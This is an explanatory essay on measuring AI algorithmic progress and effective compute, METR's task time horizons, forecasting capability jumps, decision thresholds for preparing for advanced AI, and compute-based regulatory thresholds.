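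In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Epoch's rate implied between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, removed or replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the inventions' effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested still gave a total gain of less than 100-fold.

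Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison to 29-fold at a higher level of performance and about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the old design's avoidable error falls with compute C as A × C^(−a), and the new design's as B × C^(−b). The new design matches the old one's error with a smaller amount of compute, C′, and the saving is:

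C ÷ C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last term is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale, as Hernandez and Brown's multiplication requires. If b is larger than a, the saving grows with C.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The first two, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

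These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards, and better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. But the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference between the curves by 25% either way. The exact multipliers are doubtful, but the researchers directly observed the transformer's advantage growing with scale.

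If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, that weakens the case for treating effective compute as a simple product of two trends. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards, but builds ever larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, Epoch's method records a tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, although all of it came from adding compute. A forecaster who projects compute and efficiency separately will expect efficiency to keep rising even if compute stops growing.

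The measured rate also depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but the growth rate is zero relative to ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient as those.

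This criticism doesn't affect the 44-fold figure, because Hernandez and Brown compared every design at one fixed level of performance. The 7.5 million figure is much less certain. Depending on which inventions mattered, the gain at AlphaGo Zero's scale could have been much larger than 25-fold, and some of it would have come from the growth in compute already included in the 300,000 figure.

### Why newer estimates range from 2-fold to 60-fold a year

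Recent estimates of falling compute or cost differ enormously, mainly because they measure different things:

| Source | What became cheaper | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | training to AlexNet's accuracy, in compute | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI | initial training to a fixed skill at predicting text, in compute | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | running a model at a fixed test score, after removing cheaper chips and competition | 2024–2025 | about 3× |
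| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | the same, in price | 2024–2025 | 5–10× |
| Roodman | running the cheapest model that reaches a fixed test score, in price | since 2023 | 13× |
| MIRI | training to a known level of capability, in compute | 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Zhu | a unit of text from a model of fixed quality, in price | 2025–2026 | 2.1× |

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval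 from 2-fold to 200-fold.

MIRI's estimate, unlike Epoch's 8-month figure, includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. MIRI's estimate also measures catching up with a capability someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can, for example, train a small model on the output of a larger one, called distillation. Hernandez and Brown also measured catching up, but they allowed every model only the ImageNet pictures. Epoch, by contrast, now counts better data as part of algorithmic progress.

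Prices for using a model fall for additional reasons. Epoch's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gave the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

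The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggested that developers briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competition removes it. If so, part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than better algorithms. The fast early fall also helps explain why an earlier Epoch AI study found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

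*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms on the price of running models. It used prices for models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep those prices close to the cost of the hardware, and then divided out the falling price of chips. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. Epoch's similar figure of 2.8-fold is for training models, not running them, so the two don't confirm each other. Byrnes thought distillation explained most of the fall in running costs. If so, small models keep improving partly because developers keep building larger ones to train them on, and this rate may also depend on growing compute.

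Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on the method, even for the same market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. It found that prices fell each year by about 10% when it followed the price of each model, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half when it adjusted for quality. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models produce so much more text. Roodman also counted the full cost of each question and still found a steep decline, probably in part because he tracked only the cheapest model that could reach each score. Buyers who always switch to that model see prices fall steeply, but those who keep buying the best model may see no fall at all.

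Several separate gains can combine to lower the cost of the same result. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, guessed that cheaper hardware accounted for a 6-fold reduction, better data for 8-fold, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5-fold, and better learning algorithms for only 5-fold.

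## Turning trends into forecasts and decisions

Growth rates in compute and efficiency are hard for most people to interpret, so Hernandez compared them with a jump people had already seen. In his 2023 interview with Clearer Thinking, he guessed that GPT-3 had 300 to 600 times the effective compute of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. GPT-3 was also much better at picking up a new task from a few examples. He expected another jump of that size about every two years for as long as the growth rates held.

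### How long the next jump should take

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a J-fold jump takes ln J ÷ ln g years. Epoch AI puts growth in frontier training compute at 5-fold a year, and its estimate for efficiency was about 3-fold. Together they give 15-fold growth a year:

ln 300 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 2.1 years

ln 600 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 2.4 years

This is close to Hernandez's two years, though the original jump was quicker: OpenAI announced GPT-3 only 15 months after GPT-2.

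The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant and that an algorithm saves the same share of compute at every scale, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make doubtful. The 5-fold rate already includes the gain from better chips, so a forecaster should not multiply by Moore's law as well. Other rates give other answers:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute per year | Time per jump |
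|---|---|---|---|
| 5× (Epoch AI) | 3× (Epoch AI, rounded) | 15× | 2.1–2.4 years |
| 5× | 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown, image models) | 8.5× | 2.7–3.0 years |
| 2.5× (growth in AI chip sales) | 3× | 7.5× | 2.8–3.2 years |
| 5× | 16× (MIRI's median) | 80× | 1.3–1.5 years |

The lowest and highest efficiency rates differ by a factor of nine, but the waiting times for the next jump differ only by a factor of two. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly when the jump will come without settling which efficiency rate is correct.

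The effects of the jump are harder to predict. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, suggested that each increase in effective compute might start to matter less, or that developers might run out of data. Hernandez saw no sign of diminishing returns, and thought a lack of money, talented researchers or better chips was more likely to stop progress than a lack of data. He expected later jumps to seem more impressive because the models were already useful. People found speech recognition frustrating through years of steady improvement, then wanted to use it once it reached about 95% accuracy.

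### Measuring what models can do

Effective compute does not show which tasks a model can do. Hernandez said that an average over many tests improves smoothly as models grow, but that scores on a single test are noisy and some abilities appear suddenly. Models also become too good for some tests to measure further progress. In 2016 or 2017, AI systems scored 70 or 80% on Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. GPT-2 or GPT-3 effectively solved them.

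In 2020 Hernandez had no good measure of output to compare with his measures of input. He suggested to Koehler and colleagues that economic value might work, and noted that private investment in AI start-ups had risen from about $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Koehler objected that investment is almost the same as the spending on compute that Hernandez had already measured. Hernandez's other idea was to ask researchers which of two results was more impressive, and to see whether the best results were coming faster.

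METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now measures ability more directly. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as:

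p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the horizon, since p is 50% when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β).

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

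The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase in horizon may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

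A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's human testers know as little about a project as a new hire would, and a computer can check the answers to most of its tasks. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

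Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared test-based horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the test-based horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks, and even a much smaller gap would matter for forecasting AI's effect on jobs.

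Epoch's index, now rising by 14 points a year, covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks, but its units are harder to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI ability, unlike the Celsius scale, never have units of constant size. If so, the index can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, and a straight line on its chart doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily.

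Extending these trends has nevertheless produced at least one good forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

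### Checking Hernandez's 2023 forecasts

Three of the forecasts Hernandez made in 2023 can be checked against later evidence. One was that spending on the largest models, which he said was growing 2 to 4 times a year, would probably keep growing for at least a few years. This has held up so far. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Hernandez thought the most expensive models of 2023 cost up to $100 million, and Grok 4 cost about $490 million two years later, an increase of about 2.2 times a year. Companies' total spending on AI is a poor test of this forecast because it also includes experiments and serving customers.

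He also called it a safe bet that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at their current rates for 10 or 20 years, of which only three have passed. AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, a little faster than Moore's law, though it hardly rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to show whether it has slowed. Hernandez based his confidence on how long the trends had already lasted, which is a much better argument for hardware than for algorithms. Moore's law went back to 1960, but his record of efficiency gains began in 2012, so he was projecting that trend forward by up to twice the length of the record.

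Hernandez's boldest forecast was at least a 10% chance that, within about ten years, AI would do his job and everyone else's at his company, Anthropic, as well as they could. METR has since studied how much AI speeds up research there. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

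Doubling the pace of research makes 10% look low, although it is not the same as doing everyone's job. The forecast runs until about 2033, and even then nobody will be able to score it, because "at least 10%" is compatible with any higher probability. Hernandez used the number to argue that AI deserved far more attention, which only required showing that the chance was high enough.

### Deciding before the argument is settled

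Hernandez had described this way of reasoning to Koehler and colleagues in 2020. He thought people should ask how likely an event would have to be for them to act differently before arguing about how likely it is. This probability is known as a decision threshold, though he called it a decision boundary. If a 1% chance is enough to justify a precaution, someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree to take it. Koehler pointed out that the threshold depends on things people may not know, such as what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Hernandez accepted this, but thought that people deciding whether to work on AI could make quick progress by asking what probability would motivate them.

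He also advised people to give some weight to both fast and slow progress. For fast progress, he argued that a modest increase in compute might matter a great deal, because human brains looked to him like chimpanzee brains scaled up about fourfold, though he knew others disputed this. He thought the best argument for slow progress was that researchers mostly measured progress on problems that weren't the most important ones. Breakthroughs as big as the transformer came only every few years, and many might still be needed. AI systems also learned inefficiently, playing the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes to master a game, which was a serious weakness in fields with only ten or a hundred examples.

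Here is an example with invented numbers. A foundation is deciding how to prepare for AI that can do every job at an AI company within ten years. It has three options, each worth $100 million if such AI arrives and nothing if it doesn't. An option is worthwhile if the probability times the benefit exceeds the cost, so the threshold is the cost divided by the benefit:

| Option | Cost | Decision threshold |
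|---|---|---|
| Commission a study | $1 million | 1% |
| Hire a permanent team | $10 million | 10% |
| Redirect most of its grants | $40 million | 40% |

Suppose people who expect fast progress put the chance at 50% and people who expect slow progress put it at 5%. Both figures are above 1%, so the foundation can commission the study without further debate. If it gives the two views equal weight, the combined chance is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5%, or 27.5%, which justifies hiring the team but not redirecting the grants. To redirect the grants, the foundation would need to put about 78% of its weight on fast progress, so more debate is useful only if it could shift the weight that far.

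Evidence may persuade people when debate can't, and Hernandez recommended deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to act on. His example was Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher who had resolved to start working on AI policy once a computer beat the best humans at Go. Hernandez thought that without such a trigger, people see each new result and feel they had expected it all along.

The foundation could choose as its trigger that METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2027. Say this has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight on fast progress from 50% to 80%:

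(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The combined chance becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%, or 41%, and the foundation redirects its grants. If it doesn't happen, the chance falls to 14%, which is still enough to keep the team.

Koehler worried that people might reach their trigger and then decide, perhaps rightly, that the achievement was less impressive than they had expected. Hernandez suggested treating such plans as 80 or 90% commitments. The foundation would have good reason to keep the option of not following its plan, since 41% is barely over its threshold.

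### Getting the measurements to decision-makers

Hernandez wanted the results to reach people who would never read a technical paper. OpenAI published each study as a short post built around one graph, for an audience that included chief executives, politicians and other researchers. He said researchers also wanted the post first, to help them decide whether to read the paper. His colleagues then took the work to the people they most wanted to see it. Brockman and Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, testified about AI to committees of the US Congress.

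Hernandez imagined that the head of a chip company might show the graph to investors as proof of demand, while a government might see from it that universities were falling behind. He found it much harder to say what the graph meant for the arrival of transformative AI, and he had only modestly shifted towards expecting faster progress.

A graph is easy to share without its caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people constantly reposting METR's chart of software tasks, often to suggest that AI would soon replace much of the workforce. OpenAI's compute graph was also easy to share without its caveats, and Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress went further than the graph's authors had.

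### Public compute and legal thresholds

In "AI and Efficiency", OpenAI recommended that governments pay for more computing power for universities, so academics could reproduce and extend companies' work. Hernandez compared AI hardware to the machines of particle physics: "I want academics to have particle accelerators too."

Several governments have since moved in this direction. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. OpenAI's study may have influenced these efforts, but so may Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which was already campaigning for a national research cloud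 in 2020. The gap remains huge. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips comparable to the H100, while Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 300 times as many.

Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Epoch estimates that Grok 4's training compute was 50 times the European threshold and 5 times the Californian one. Compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before they have a finished model to test.

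Hernandez said in 2020 that a forecast that counts compute and ignores algorithms will fail, and fixed thresholds gradually change in meaning for the same reason. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. Developers could then match a model just over California's threshold today using only 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new models. Meanwhile, frontier training runs grow tenfold about every 1.4 years, so a threshold set to catch only the largest models soon catches many more. The European Commission can respond to both problems because the AI Act lets it change the threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.
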